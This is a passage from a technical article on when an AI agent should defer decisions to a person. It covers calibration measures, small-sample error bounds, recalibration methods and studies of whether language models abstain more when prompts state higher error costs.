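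Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues (2023), in *U-Calibration*, study a forecaster who makes a long series of predictions for a user with unknown costs. They first show that a good Brier score does not guarantee good decisions for every such user. In terms of deferral, their example is an agent that would get half of its cases wrong if it never deferred. For each case, it says it is certain that its decision is right or certain that it is wrong, and these claims are correct 80% of the time. Its Brier score is 0.20, better than the 0.25 it would get by always saying 50%. Suppose an error costs $100 and a check costs $10. The agent acts on half the cases and gets a fifth of those wrong, so errors cost $10 per case and checks cost $5, for a total of $15. An agent that always said 50% would defer every case and pay $10 per case. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that every bounded proper scoring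 rule has this problem for some user.

Their solution is to measure the largest regret under any bounded proper scoring rule, which they call the U-calibration error. Regret here compares the forecaster with one who always states the overall frequency. They prove several results about it:

- It is low exactly when every possible user has low regret.
- It is at most four times the usual calibration error, so calibrated forecasts are safe for every user.
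- Checking only users with a single threshold gives the error to within a factor of two.
- Over T predictions, an algorithm can keep it to the order of √T, even if an adversary chooses the outcomes. No algorithm can do that for ordinary calibration error.

The comparison is easy to pass, since always stating the overall frequency means either always acting or always deferring. U-calibration therefore protects an owner from an agent that is worse than no agent, but an agent can be U-calibrated and still perform poorly.

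### What an average can hide

The margins in these guarantees are fractions of the largest possible loss. If an error costs $10,000, a margin of 0.001 is $10 per case. If a check costs $2, an agent that always deferred would meet the guarantee, so the guarantee is useless to the owner at that cost. The √T result has the same problem. Over 10,000 cases √T is 100, so if the constant in front were 1, the allowed regret would be $100 per case, or 1% of an error's cost.

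Averages have the opposite weakness, because an agent can score well on average and still be disastrous at the true cost. Sharma proves that when an owner has one exact threshold, regret at that threshold can exceed any fixed multiple of the regret under a loss that spreads its weight smoothly across thresholds. Only a weaker bound holds. For the Brier score, it is the square root of the excess score, so an excess of 0.0001 allows a regret of up to 1% of an error's cost.

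This can happen with the database agent under its cost ranges from the earlier sections. When the true error probability is 1.02%, an agent that reports just under 0.02% always acts, and one that reports 10% always defers.

| | Always acts | Always defers |
|---|---|---|
| Average regret, Brier weights | 0.05% of an error's cost | 4.0% of an error's cost |
| Average regret, log loss weights | 0.48% of an error's cost | 1.1% of an error's cost |
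| Regret if an error costs $10,000 and a check $2 | $100 | $0 |
| Regret if an error costs $100 and a check $10 | $0 | $8.98 |

The agent that always acts does better on both bounded scores, by a factor of about 80 on the Brier version. The agent that always defers does better on minimax regret in dollars. The first agent's mistake raises its Brier score only from 0.0101 to 0.0102, a difference that most tests would miss.

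Part of the disagreement comes from measuring losses in units of errors instead of dollars, which exaggerates the cost of needless checks when errors are cheap. The rest comes from averaging, since the overconfident agent's loss is large only at the bottom of the range, where the Brier score puts little weight. Log loss reduces the problem but still ranks the two agents in the wrong order for an owner whose errors turn out to cost $10,000. A developer can catch such cases by plotting regret in dollars at several cost pairs, including the most extreme, and reporting the largest value next to the average.

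## How accurate must the error probabilities be?

Every threshold so far assumes calibrated error probabilities. An owner can check calibration by counting errors. But the threshold falls as the cost of an error rises, and at a very low threshold there are hardly any errors to count.

### Counting cases without an error

Suppose the owner of the database agent logs n deletions that the agent rated about equally risky, and none of them was wrong. If the true error rate were 3/n or higher, the chance of seeing no errors would be at most about 5%, so 3/n is approximately a 95% upper bound on the error rate. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this "rule of three" to surgeons who claimed no deaths or complications in their series of endoscopic operations. The rule works well when n is above 30.

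Dividing 3 by a threshold gives the number of error-free cases needed to show that a group of cases belongs below it:

| Minimax-regret threshold for the database agent | Error-free cases needed |
|---|---|
| 0.93% (one pair of costs for every case) | about 320 |
| 0.12% (case by case) | about 2,500 |
| 0.012% (case by case, if an error could cost $100,000) | about 25,000 |

A single error in the log raises the number of cases required for the 0.12% threshold to about 4,000. A good agent can also fail the test. An agent whose true error rate is half the threshold has only a 22% chance of getting through the required number of cases without an error, and one at a tenth of the threshold has a 74% chance. The cases must also resemble the ones in question, since 2,500 deletions with a risk near 0.01% are weak evidence about deletions with a risk near 0.1%. *Resolution-Aware Experimental Design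 under Partial Identifiability* (2026) proves a similar limit for procedures that assume nothing about the distribution of the data.

The bound can be consistent with a wide range of conclusions. In an example from *The First Positive* (2022), a test for a very rare condition has produced no false positives in 13,000 cases, but the chance that a positive result is correct could still be anywhere from 1.7% to 100%.

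The expected cost of acting depends on the average of the plausible error rates, so using their upper bound as the error probability overstates the cost. After 600 error-free deletions the upper bound is 0.5%, so an agent using it would defer at a threshold of 0.12%. The average is 0.17% under a uniform prior over error rates, which also favours deferring, and 0.08% under the Jeffreys prior, another standard choice, which favours acting. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2022) warns about both the upper bound's pessimism and the dependence on the prior, and recommends a prior based on what the owner knows. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* adds that combining several upper bounds compounds the pessimism.

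### A stated 0.1% and a true 1%

Suppose the agent estimates a 0.1% error probability for each deletion in a group, but 1% of them are wrong. It carries them out under either of its minimax-regret thresholds, 0.12% or 0.93%.

| Per deletion | An error costs $10,000, a check $2 | An error costs $100, a check $10 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost of acting, by the agent's figure | $10 | $0.10 |
| True expected cost of acting | $100 | $1 |
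| Cost of deferring | $2 | $10 |
| Regret of acting | $98 | $0 |

The owner accepted a worst regret of $8 on these cases but faces one of $98. Overstating the error probability does much less harm. If the agent states 1% when the truth is 0.1%, it defers, and the owner's worst regret rises from $9.00 to $9.90.

An owner with enough cases can detect an inaccuracy of this size. In 300 deletions, the chance of two or more errors is less than 4% if the stated error rate of 0.1% is right, but 80% if the true rate is 1%. Detecting that a stated 0.01% is really 0.1% takes about 3,000 deletions.

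Expected calibration error (ECE), the usual summary of calibration, is the average gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Like the Brier score, it can hide the problem. If the overconfident group makes up a tenth of all deletions and the rest are calibrated, ECE is 0.0009, which looks excellent. At the top of the cost range, the loss from that group is still $9.80 per deletion, averaged over all deletions.

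ECE is also hard to measure. Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues (2025), in *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?*, show that data cannot give a reliable estimate of it in many practical cases, such as when scores vary continuously. Their alternative, Cutoff Calibration Error, is the largest total gap between outcomes and stated probabilities over any interval of probabilities, divided by the total number of cases. They prove that no non-decreasing adjustment of the probabilities could reduce the average loss by more than twice this error. For the reject rule, the loss is a share of C. The example above has a cutoff error of 0.0009, so at C = $10,000 the bound is $18 per case, nine times the price of a $2 check.

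Small samples also make it hard to judge very high probabilities. *EVEREST* (2026), a forecaster of rare solar flares, gave only eight test periods a probability above 0.8. All eight had flares, but the forecasts were between 0.80 and 0.83, so the ECE in this range was 0.19. The paper attributes the gap to the small sample but also calls the model highly trustworthy in this range. Eight correct forecasts are weak evidence for that, since a model with a true error rate of 31% would get all eight right 5% of the time.

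### What recalibration can and cannot repair

Recalibration replaces each stated probability with the error rate observed among cases that received it. To work out how much this helps, *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2025) splits the regret from using estimated instead of true probabilities into a calibration part and a grouping part.

Recalibration removes the regret caused by miscalibration. Let c be the error rate observed among cases with a given stated probability, and r the cost ratio. If c and the stated probability fall on opposite sides of r, the regret is C × |c − r| per case, as with a misplaced threshold. Otherwise it is zero. With a threshold of 1%, an agent that states 5% when the error rate is 15% incurs no such regret, because both values are above the threshold.

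The grouping part remains after recalibration because cases with the same stated probability can have different true probabilities. Suppose a calibrated agent gives 400 deletions a 1% error probability, but the true probability is 0.1% for half of them and 1.9% for the other half. If an error costs $500 and a check costs $5, acting on all of them costs an average of $5 per case, the same as deferring them all. An agent that could tell the halves apart would act on the safer half, at an average of $0.50 each, and defer the rest, for an overall average of $2.75. Recalibration can't save the $2.25 difference because it gives all 400 deletions the same number.

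Perez-Lebel and colleagues bound the grouping regret using the grouping loss, which is the variance of the true probabilities within a group. When c equals r, the regret is at least C times the variance and at most half of C times the standard deviation. In the example, these bounds are $0.04 and $2.25. The gap between the bounds can be large at a threshold as low as 1%, although Perez-Lebel and colleagues call them informative.

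They tested the theory on hate-speech detection, using 6 pre-trained models, 14 datasets, 9 methods of improving a model after training and 11 thresholds between 1% and 99%. The table shows how well their regret estimates predicted the actual gains. An r² of 1 means a perfect linear relationship.

| Gain | r² with their estimate | r² with the usual measures |
|---|---|---|
| Recalibration by isotonic regression | 0.88 | very low for calibration errors |
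| Further training or modelling, beyond recalibration | about 0.5 | at most 0.1 |
| Fine-tuning, total gain | 0.83 | at most 0.2 |

Isotonic regression gave larger gains than any other recalibration method and was at least ten times faster. Fine-tuning the model's last layer, or stacking a second model on top, did better still because these methods can separate cases that the original model treated alike. But they can be prohibitively slow, and one kind of stacking took ten million times as much computing time as isotonic regression. A faster method divides the cases into regions and recalibrates each region separately, but its gains were smaller. For example, an owner might recalibrate imported records separately from those typed in by hand.

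The results may not carry over to very expensive errors. The lowest threshold tested was 1%, and the calibration curve behind the estimates had only 15 equal-sized groups. If most of an agent's cases are very safe, a single group can average together risks of 0.01% and 0.5%.

An owner who trusts the ranking but not the probabilities can set the threshold by counting errors on a calibration sample. *Ask for More Than Bayes Optimal* (Ndaoud, Radchenko and Rava, 2024) does this to reach a target error rate with as few deferrals as possible. In one simulation with 5,000 calibration cases and a target of 10%, the method stayed close to the target and deferred almost as few cases as possible. A much lower target would leave few errors to count, since 5,000 decided cases would contain only six errors at a rate of 0.12%, compared with 500 at 10%.

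### Why the hull and isotonic regression agree

Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher score should never mean a lower risk. The standard algorithm, "pool adjacent violators" (PAV), has three steps:

1. Sort the cases by stated risk and find the error rate of each group.
2. If a group has a lower error rate than the safer group before it, merge the two.
3. Repeat until the error rates never fall.

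Suppose a log of 1,000 deletions, in five groups of 200, looks like this:

| Stated risk | Wrong deletions | Observed error rate | After isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5% | 3 | 1.5% | 1% |
| 2% | 1 | 0.5% | 1% |
| 5% | 12 | 6% | 6% |
| 20% | 40 | 20% | 20% |

The second and third groups are in the wrong order, so the algorithm merges them. On an ROC plot, the threshold that separates them gives a point below the convex hull, and the hull passes over it in a straight line. Each straight segment of the hull corresponds to one merged group. If the group's error rate is q, the segment has the same slope as the iso-performance lines for a cost ratio of q. Deferring the group is therefore worthwhile when d/C is below q, and the reject rule gives the same result when applied to the recalibrated probability. *PAV and the ROC Convex Hull* (Fawcett and Niculescu-Mizil,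 2007) shows that merging groups this way and taking the convex hull are equivalent in general.

This makes isotonic regression attractive when costs are unknown. *The PAV algorithm optimizes binary proper scoring rules* (2013) proves that, among non-decreasing adjustments, it is optimal for every regular proper scoring rule. *On the Interpretability of Conditional Probability Estimates in the Agnostic Setting* (2015) proves that it never increases the loss, whatever the ratio between the costs of the two types of error. But the second guarantee applies only to the data used for recalibration.

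On new data, both methods can do badly. Isotonic regression estimates a 0% error rate for the safest group, so the agent would never defer those cases, although 200 cases without an error rule out only rates above about 1.5%. Suppose also that the original probabilities were right and the log differed from them only by chance. If an error costs $600 and a check costs $5, the agent would defer all 400 merged cases and waste $2 on average on each of the 200 whose true risk is 0.5%.

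Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve with only two adjustable numbers, so it is less likely to fit noise. *Threshold Choice Methods* (2011) and *Large-scale probabilistic prediction with and without validity guarantees* (2015) cite evidence that isotonic regression overfits more when data are scarce. However, Platt scaling assumes the shape of the curve, and Rossellini and colleagues give an example in which its cutoff error stays high however much data it has. Isotonic regression has a finite-sample guarantee on that error. An owner with a few hundred cases might reasonably start with Platt scaling and switch to isotonic regression later, but a few hundred cases are too few to estimate a 0.1% risk well with either method.

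The accuracy of the probabilities also depends on the learning method. Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana (2005) found in *Predicting Good Probabilities with Supervised Learning* that naive Bayes pushes probabilities towards 0 and 1. This may explain why naive Bayes did worse than a trivial policy at extreme thresholds in Drummond and Holte's sonar test.

### When errors become more common

Calibration can also fail after a successful check if the share of cases in each class changes. Under "label shift", the class shares change but the cases within each class look the same as before. *A General Framework for Abstention Under Label Shift* (Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar, 2018) gives the example of a classifier built when 0.01% of people had a disease. During an outbreak, it labels 1% of patients positive, but the true share could be higher because its probabilities are still based on the earlier,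 lower rate.

If the new shares are known, the agent can correct for them by multiplying the odds of an error in every case by the same factor. Suppose 1% of proposed deletions used to be wrong and 5% are now. The odds have risen from 1/99 to 5/95, so the factor is 5.2. The agent can instead keep its old probabilities and lower its threshold. If an error costs $500 and a check costs $5, the threshold falls from 1% to 0.19%, the same threshold it would use if the shares had not changed and an error cost about $2,600.

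If nobody has labelled the new cases, the owner must estimate the shares. Saerens and colleagues (2002) start from the old shares, correct every probability, average the corrected probabilities to get new shares, and repeat until the shares settle. A simpler method uses known error rates. The strict fraud detector flags 45% of fraudulent accounts and 5% of honest ones, so if it now flags 9% of all accounts, 10% of all accounts must be fraudulent. Alexandari and colleagues prefer a maximum-likelihood estimate applied to carefully recalibrated probabilities. They then use the corrected probabilities to estimate how much deferring each set of cases would improve the owner's chosen measure.

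These methods fail if the cases themselves change, as when a new data source causes a kind of mistake that the agent has never seen. For example, in a test of *Just Ask Jev* (2026), a detector of alignment failures in AI systems, the ECE was 0.047 when all the benchmarks were pooled, but the median within a single benchmark was 0.168, compared with 0.074 expected from perfect calibration on samples of that size. The detector ranked cases well, with a median AUC of 0.905, but its average probability differed from a benchmark's true share of positives by a median of 12.5 percentage points. Saerens's method made its results worse. Setting the threshold on ten labelled items raised the median F1 score, which combines the share of positives caught and the share of flags that are right, from 0.71 to 0.79, but slightly lowered the score on a set with validated labels.

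Labels from the new setting help only if they include enough of the rare class. In *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift* (2026), the method needed nine cases with the event to set a finite threshold, but its 31 calibration cases contained about seven on average, which led to a high rate of human review. With 45 calibration cases, 22% of random splits still had too few cases with the event.

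### Withholding a single answer

When evidence is thin, a system can report an interval instead of a single probability. *Large-scale probabilistic prediction with and without validity guarantees* studies Venn–Abers predictors, which apply isotonic regression twice, once as if the new case were positive and once as if it were negative. For the group with no errors in 200 deletions, this gives error probabilities of 0% and 0.5%, which reflect the uncertainty better than 0% alone.

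Credal classifiers get their intervals from a set of priors. *Credal Classification based on AODE and compression coefficients* (Corani and Antonucci, 2012) averages the predictions of many simple models, but lets each model's prior weight vary. Suppose three models put a deletion's error probability at 0.02%, 0.1% and 2%, and all three fit past data equally well. With equal weights, the average is 0.71%. If the weights can vary but each must be at least 1%, the average ranges from 0.04% to 1.96%. The minimum is necessary because the classifier could never learn from data if any weight could be zero.

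The classifier rules out a class only if another class is more probable under every prior, and it returns all the classes that remain. In Corani and Antonucci's experiments, ordinary classifiers were less accurate on the cases where the credal classifier returned several classes. For an agent, the same test would compare expected costs. Suppose a check costs $5. Across the whole interval above, acting is cheaper if an error costs $100, and deferring is cheaper if an error costs $20,000. If an error costs $500, the cheaper choice depends on which probability in the interval is correct.

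Sending every unsettled case to a person would ignore the size of the possible losses. If an error costs $500 and a check costs $8, the threshold is 1.6%, which is inside the interval for the error probability. On average, acting could cost up to $1.81 more than deferring, but deferring could cost up to $7.80 more than acting. The minimax-regret choice is therefore to act.

### Intervals for both probabilities and costs

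Suppose the error probability lies between e1 and e2, and the costs lie within their own ranges. Acting has its worst regret when errors are both most likely and most expensive, and deferring when they are least likely and cheapest. Under minimax regret, the agent should therefore defer when

e2 × C2 + e1 × C1 > d1 + d2.

The probabilities and error costs appear only as products. If a stated probability could be wrong by a factor of k in either direction, the result is the same as trusting it and widening the error-cost range to run from C1/k to k × C2. For the database agent, whose costs range from $100 to $10,000 for an error and from $2 to $10 for a check, this gives:

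| Probabilities may be wrong by a factor of | Contested zone | Minimax-regret threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02% to 10% | 0.12% |
| 3 | 0.007% to 30% | 0.04% |
| 10 | 0.002% to 100% | 0.012% |

If the stated probabilities can be off by a factor of 10, none is clearly high enough on its own to justify deferral. But the true probability can't exceed 100%, so the table overstates the uncertainty for high probabilities.

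Widening the cost range doesn't work when the probabilities may be off by a fixed number of percentage points, because the equivalent factor then differs from case to case. In *Decision-Making under Miscalibration*, Rothblum and Yona (2022) assume known costs and find the threshold with the smallest worst-case regret when every stated probability could be off by up to α. If α is no larger than the usual threshold r, and r is below 50%, the threshold stays at r. If α is larger than r, the threshold falls to 2r − α, or to zero if that is negative. The threshold falls because a risk can't be negative, so a small stated probability can be too low by more than it can be too high. In traumatic brain injury data, they find realistic cases where the adjusted threshold led to better decisions.

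If α is 0.2 percentage points and the costs also vary over the database agent's full ranges, the agent should defer everything. Even when it states a probability of zero, the true probability could be 0.2%, so acting could lose $18 more than deferring, while deferring could lose at most $10 more than acting. Applying their formula to the minimax-regret threshold, r = 0.12%, instead gives a threshold of 0.04%, because the formula doesn't combine the highest probability with the highest cost.

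Widening the cost range also affects every case, even when the probabilities are wrong for only some. If the agent underestimates the risk tenfold only for imported records, widening the range for all deletions would lower the threshold to about 0.012% and send the employee many deletions whose probabilities were already accurate. Multiplying the probabilities for imported records by ten would correct the error without affecting other deletions.

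## Do language models abstain more when errors are said to cost more?

The owner of a language-model agent can obtain an error probability from the model and use ordinary code to compare it with a threshold based on the costs. She can also state the costs in the prompt, for example by saying that a wrong answer loses nine points, and let the model decide whether to defer. Most research on this has models answer questions rather than take actions, and a model defers by replying "I don't know" or "I abstain".

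With a threshold in code, a change in costs always moves behaviour in the right direction. If the owner raises her estimate of the error cost, the threshold falls, and the agent defers the cases between the old and new thresholds as well as everything it deferred before. If the costs are in the prompt, the change has an effect only if the model responds to it. According to *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026), this requires that abstaining be an available reply and that the model have a usable estimate of its probability of being right and compare it with the threshold.

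### A confidence target in the prompt

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and zero for anything else, so a guess never scores worse than an abstention. Adam Kalai and colleagues, whose proposal Moon describes, want evaluations to state a confidence target t in the prompt. A right answer scores 1, a wrong one 0 and an abstention t. Each score is t higher than in the scheme that led to the Brier score earlier, so answering still has a higher expected score than abstaining only when the probability of being right exceeds t. With a target of 90%, the model should therefore abstain when its error probability exceeds 10%.

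If a right answer scores 1 and an abstention 0, a target of 50% corresponds to a penalty of 1 point for each error, 75% to a penalty of 3 and 90% to a penalty of 9.

Kalai and colleagues tested their wording on four frontier models. All four abstained more as the target rose, but at targets of 75% and 90%, they all scored lower than a model that never answered.

### Small models that abstain without following the target

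Using questions with short factual answers, Moon tested whether decisions follow the target in 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters: OLMo 2, OLMo 3, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3. On 500 of the questions, Moon varied the target and whether the prompt told the model to reply only with an answer or with "I abstain". The table gives the average share of questions on which the models abstained.

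| Target in the prompt | Without the reply line | With the reply line |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 54% |
| 50% | 24% | 93% |
| 75% | 20% | 91% |
| 90% | 19% | 92% |

The reply line greatly raised abstention, while raising the target from 50% to 90% slightly lowered it. Without the reply line, raising the target lowered abstention by 5.5 percentage points. An evaluator who saw only the 92% might conclude that the models were careful because the target was high.

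Moon also looked at individual questions. A model that follows the rule, and whose estimates don't depend on the target, should never abstain at one target and answer the same question at a higher one. Without the reply line, the models did this on 13.5% of questions on average, and one version did it on 40%.

A model that abstained on 92% of questions at every target could still be following the rule if it thought nearly all its answers were less than 50% likely to be right. That belief would be far too pessimistic, since recalibrated confidence scores were high enough to justify answering 46% of the questions at the 50% target, and 71% of those answers were right.

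In another test, Moon gave each model its own answer, the probability that the answer was right, and the target, so that it had nothing to estimate, and asked whether to give the answer or abstain. On a scale where following the rule scores 1 and ignoring the target scores 0, the 12 versions averaged 0.04. They scored 0.18 when the prompt contained the numbers but no question. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, scored 0.46 and 0.31, but when they answered questions themselves, raising the target from 50% to 90% increased their abstention by only about 3 points. So a model may be able to apply the rule to numbers it is given and still not apply it to its own answers.

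### Larger models, thresholds and penalties

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, got a clearer response from larger models (GPT-4o, DeepSeek's 671-billion-parameter model, Qwen 80B and Gemma 3 27B). They asked 1,000 factual questions with four options each. The prompt told the model to estimate privately the chance that its answer was right, answer if this exceeded T%, and otherwise output "5" to ask a better-informed model. They varied T from 0 to 100 in steps of 10. Both the stated threshold and the model's own confidence strongly predicted abstention.

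However, the models' abstention rates were often far from what the rule prescribes. According to Moon, GPT-4o abstained on 47% of the questions at a threshold of 10%, even though a random guess among four options is right 25% of the time. The result also depended on wording. With the original prompt, Gemma abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. Kumaran and colleagues then generated 20 paraphrases and kept one that produced 100% abstention at a threshold of 100%. Choosing a prompt this way is reasonable for studying how abstention works, but it makes the result weak evidence of what an ordinary prompt would do.

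The same study shows that models probably already have a confidence signal that affects whether they abstain. By altering Gemma's internal activations along a direction associated with confidence, Kumaran and colleagues moved its abstention rate between 7% and 66.5%. But models may use the signal poorly. When GPT-4o could abstain without a stated threshold, it answered 43.4% of the questions and got 69% of those right, compared with 64% when it had to answer everything. On a separate set of questions, its confidence was higher for a right answer than for a wrong one about 90% of the time. If that held here, GPT-4o would have got at least 81% right by answering the same number of questions, starting with those it was most confident about.

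Stating a penalty seems to work less well than stating a threshold. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) gave 11 frontier models questions in school mathematics, medicine and graduate-level science, and told them an error would lose 1, 5, 25 or 100 points. The models, which included Gemini 2.5 Pro, Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek-Reasoner, typically abstained on less than 1% of questions and got more than 10% wrong, whatever the penalty. A model that answers every question and gets 10% wrong averages 0.8 points at a penalty of 1 and −9.1 at a penalty of 100, and it would score higher by never answering once the penalty exceeds 9.

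In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) varied all three payoffs for GPT-5 mini on PopQA, a set of factual questions, many about obscure subjects. The thresholds in the table follow from the payoffs, and the shares answered are calculated from the published error rates.

| Right / wrong / abstain | Abstain when the error probability exceeds | Share answered | Errors among answers |
|---|---|---|---|
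| +1 / −1 / +0.4 | 30% | about 69% | 42% |
| +100 / −1 / +0.4 | 98.6% | about 75% | 45% |
| +1 / −100 / +0.4 | 0.6% | about 69% | 43% |
| +1 / −1 / +40 | 0% | about 43% | 29% |

Multiplying the error penalty by 100 should have lowered the abstention threshold from a 30% chance of error to 0.6%, but the model's behaviour hardly changed. Changing the reward for abstaining had a larger effect, though the model still answered about two in five questions when abstaining earned as much as 40 right answers.

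This appears to conflict with Moon's results, because t in Kalai and colleagues' wording is also a reward for abstaining. Moon suggests that offering any reward matters more than its size. The rewards also differ in size, since t never exceeds the value of a right answer, while the reward that changed GPT-5 mini's behavior was 40 times that value.

### Why the results differ

Moon reports two more studies in which models were told the penalty for errors, and their results also disagree. Cheng-Kuang Wu and colleagues (2025) found that frontier models declined to answer more multiple-choice questions as the penalty grew, though not as many as the scoring required. In a 2026 test called RiskEval, abstention barely changed with the penalty.

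| Study | Models whose prompts varied the stakes | Released | Effect of higher stated stakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moon | 12 versions of OLMo 2, OLMo 3, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3 | 2024–2025 | none, or slightly less abstention |
| Kumaran and colleagues | GPT-4o, DeepSeek, Qwen 80B, Gemma 3 | 2024–2025 | more abstention, but not at the stated threshold |
| Mohamadi and colleagues | 11 models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro | mostly 2025 | almost none |
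| Zong and colleagues | GPT-5 mini | 2025 | almost none for the error penalty, more for the abstention reward |

Part of the explanation is that prompts differ in how much they require the model to work out. A model can apply a stated threshold directly, but it must first convert a penalty of 9 to a threshold of 90%. Kumaran and colleagues' prompt also spelled out the steps and listed abstention as its own numbered option. Similarly, Wu and colleagues found that models chose better when answering, estimating confidence and calculating the expected score were separate steps.

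Model size probably matters too. Moon's small models did not follow a threshold even when it was given to them ready-made, and in three model families the larger model responded more when given the probability. The models in the table are one to two years old, so newer ones may do better, but an owner can't assume this because more capable models did not reliably respond better to penalties. Mohamadi and colleagues found that the reasoning models in their test were sometimes among the least responsive.

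### Putting the threshold outside the model

Moon compared the "I abstain" prompt with an external threshold on P(True), the probability the model gives to "true" when shown a proposed answer and asked whether it is correct. Moon recalibrated these scores by isotonic regression, using labelled answers from the same set of questions.

| Target | Answered with the prompt | Answered with the external threshold | Points above never answering, prompt | Points above never answering, external threshold |
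|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7% | 46% | 0.025 | 0.092 |
| 75% | 9% | 17% | 0.008 | 0.012 |
| 90% | 8% | 4% | −0.005 | 0.001 |

The external threshold responded to the target because it was designed to. It did clearly better than the other method at a 50% target, but at 75% the difference was within the margin of error, and at 90% neither method did much better than never answering. At 75%, the external threshold without recalibration did worse than never answering.

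The calibration labels have to come from similar questions. When Moon calibrated on TriviaQA and applied the result to PopQA, the system answered 29% of questions at the 75% target and again did worse than never answering. For OLMo 3, 100 labelled questions were too few to beat never answering at that target, but 200 were enough. An external threshold lets the owner control how often the system answers, but the value of those answers still depends on the probabilities.

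Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, compared external thresholds with training the model to abstain, using Qwen3-14B, a 2025 model. They subtract t from Kalai and colleagues' scores, so never answering scores 0. For their "learned selector", they trained a copy of the model on 8,000 labelled answers to judge whether an answer is correct. They tested on 2,000 questions from TriviaQA and 500 from NQ-Open, at targets of 65% and 85%. The table averages results across the two targets.

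| Method | TriviaQA: answered | TriviaQA: errors among answers | TriviaQA: score | NQ-Open: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target in the prompt only | 79% | 43% | −0.141 | −0.279 |
| Best trained abstention policy | 28% | 22% | 0.009 | −0.023 |
| Threshold on calibrated P(True) | 20% | 23% | 0.024 | −0.031 |
| Threshold on the learned selector | 31% | 15% | 0.043 | −0.012 |
| Never answering | 0% | – | 0 | 0 |

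The selector beat the P(True) threshold in all three training runs, and it kept its advantage after people checked part of the automatic grading. The trained policies varied so much between runs that the differences among them were inconclusive. Terven and colleagues did all their training and calibration on TriviaQA. When they tested the methods on a new dataset, NQ-Open, none did better than never answering.

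The methods differed most in how they responded to a change of target. When the target rose from 65% to 85%, the share of TriviaQA questions answered fell from 41% to 21% with the selector and by only 2 percentage points with the best trained policy. With the calibrated P(True) threshold, it fell from 40% to two questions out of 2,000. An external threshold can respond strongly to the target and still be of little use if the score rarely reaches high values.

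### Training for a penalty

Terven and colleagues' training method explains part of the weak response. Reinforcement learning compares several sampled replies to a question and favours those that score above the group's average. If all the replies are answers, raising the target from 65% to 85% lowers every score by 0.2 points, whether the answer is right or wrong. The average also falls by 0.2, so the comparison doesn't change and the model learns nothing about the target. It learns about the target only from groups that contain both answers and abstentions.

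Mohamadi and colleagues trained a separate model for each error penalty, which avoided having to teach one model about many costs. Their method, Reinforced Hesitation, gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for an error. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on logic puzzles with λ at 0, 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20. The model trained with λ at 0 almost never abstained and got about 15% of the puzzles wrong. The one trained with λ at 1 got fewer than 2% wrong, abstaining on about 10% of the easier puzzles and 60% of the harder ones. The one trained with λ at 20 learned to abstain on everything.

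They repeated the experiment with Qwen3.5-4B on competition mathematics. The last two columns follow from the published shares.

| Penalty in training | Right | Wrong | Score if an error loses 1 point | Score if an error loses 20 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.6% | 11.4% | 0.77 | −1.39 |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.3% | **0.81** | −0.37 |
| 10 | 62.9% | 2.8% | 0.60 | **0.08** |

Each of these models makes a different trade-off between errors and abstentions, and which one is best depends on the penalty for an error. The model trained with a penalty of 1 scores higher than the one trained with a penalty of 10 when an error loses less than about 7 points. If an error loses 100 points, even the most cautious of the three scores −2.1, so never answering is better than using any of them.

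A single model that reads the penalty from its prompt would be more convenient than a separate model for each penalty. Mohamadi and colleagues trained one with penalties drawn at random from 0, 1, 2, 5 and 10. Its abstention rate rose by only 8 percentage points as the stated penalty went from 0 to 10, compared with 34 points for the separate models. A model trained at the average penalty of 3.6 did slightly better, which suggests that the varying penalty acted partly as noise during training. Moon reports that Jiayun Wu and colleagues also found decisions insensitive to a threshold in the prompt after reinforcement learning.

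Moon tried supervised training instead. An OLMo 3 model adapted using targets of 50% and 90% answered 31% of questions at the 50% target but only 17% at 30%, an unseen target that should have made it answer more. After training at four targets, the model mostly answered more questions at lower targets, as it should. However, adding an instruction to keep replies to a few words raised the share that the original adaptation answered at the 75% target from 1% to about 93%. The version trained at four targets had the same weakness. A developer could easily add such an instruction for unrelated reasons.

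In Mohamadi and colleagues' mathematics test, the separately trained models also did better than an external threshold at higher penalties, and equally well when errors carried no penalty. With the external threshold, answers were released only if a comparison model, trained to state its confidence, was confident enough. Terven and colleagues found the reverse, but in a very different set-up. They trained each model for several targets on only 504 questions, and the task was to recall facts. In mathematics, training can also change how the model works on a problem and when it gives up. Terven and colleagues' external selector was a trained model, so a better score may matter as much as where the threshold is set.

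### When each error has its own cost

The studies so far give every error the same cost. *UtilityBench* assigns a separate cost to each of 15,000 questions. Half have an answer, and half should be refused, for example because information is missing. Language models judged which mistakes in small groups of questions would be most and least harmful, and the benchmark converts these judgments into costs. On a sample of 1,500 questions, the models' ranking correlated at 0.71 with a ranking from 25 human annotators.

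A right answer or a justified refusal earns 1 point, an error loses L points, and an unnecessary refusal loses 2. On an answerable question, the model should answer when its probability of being right is at least (L − 2)/(1 + L). This threshold is 86% when L is 20 and 98.5% when L is 200. The main measure, UtilityAUC, runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a system ranks useful replies above mistakes that lose points.

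The 20 models tested range from GPT-5, released in 2025, to 2026 models such as GPT-5.6 Sol. The table shows four of them.

| Model | Answerable questions right | Refusals when required | UtilityAUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 61% | 80% | 0.735 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 75% | 62% | 0.730 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 70% | 82% | 0.779 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 62% | 92% | 0.823 |

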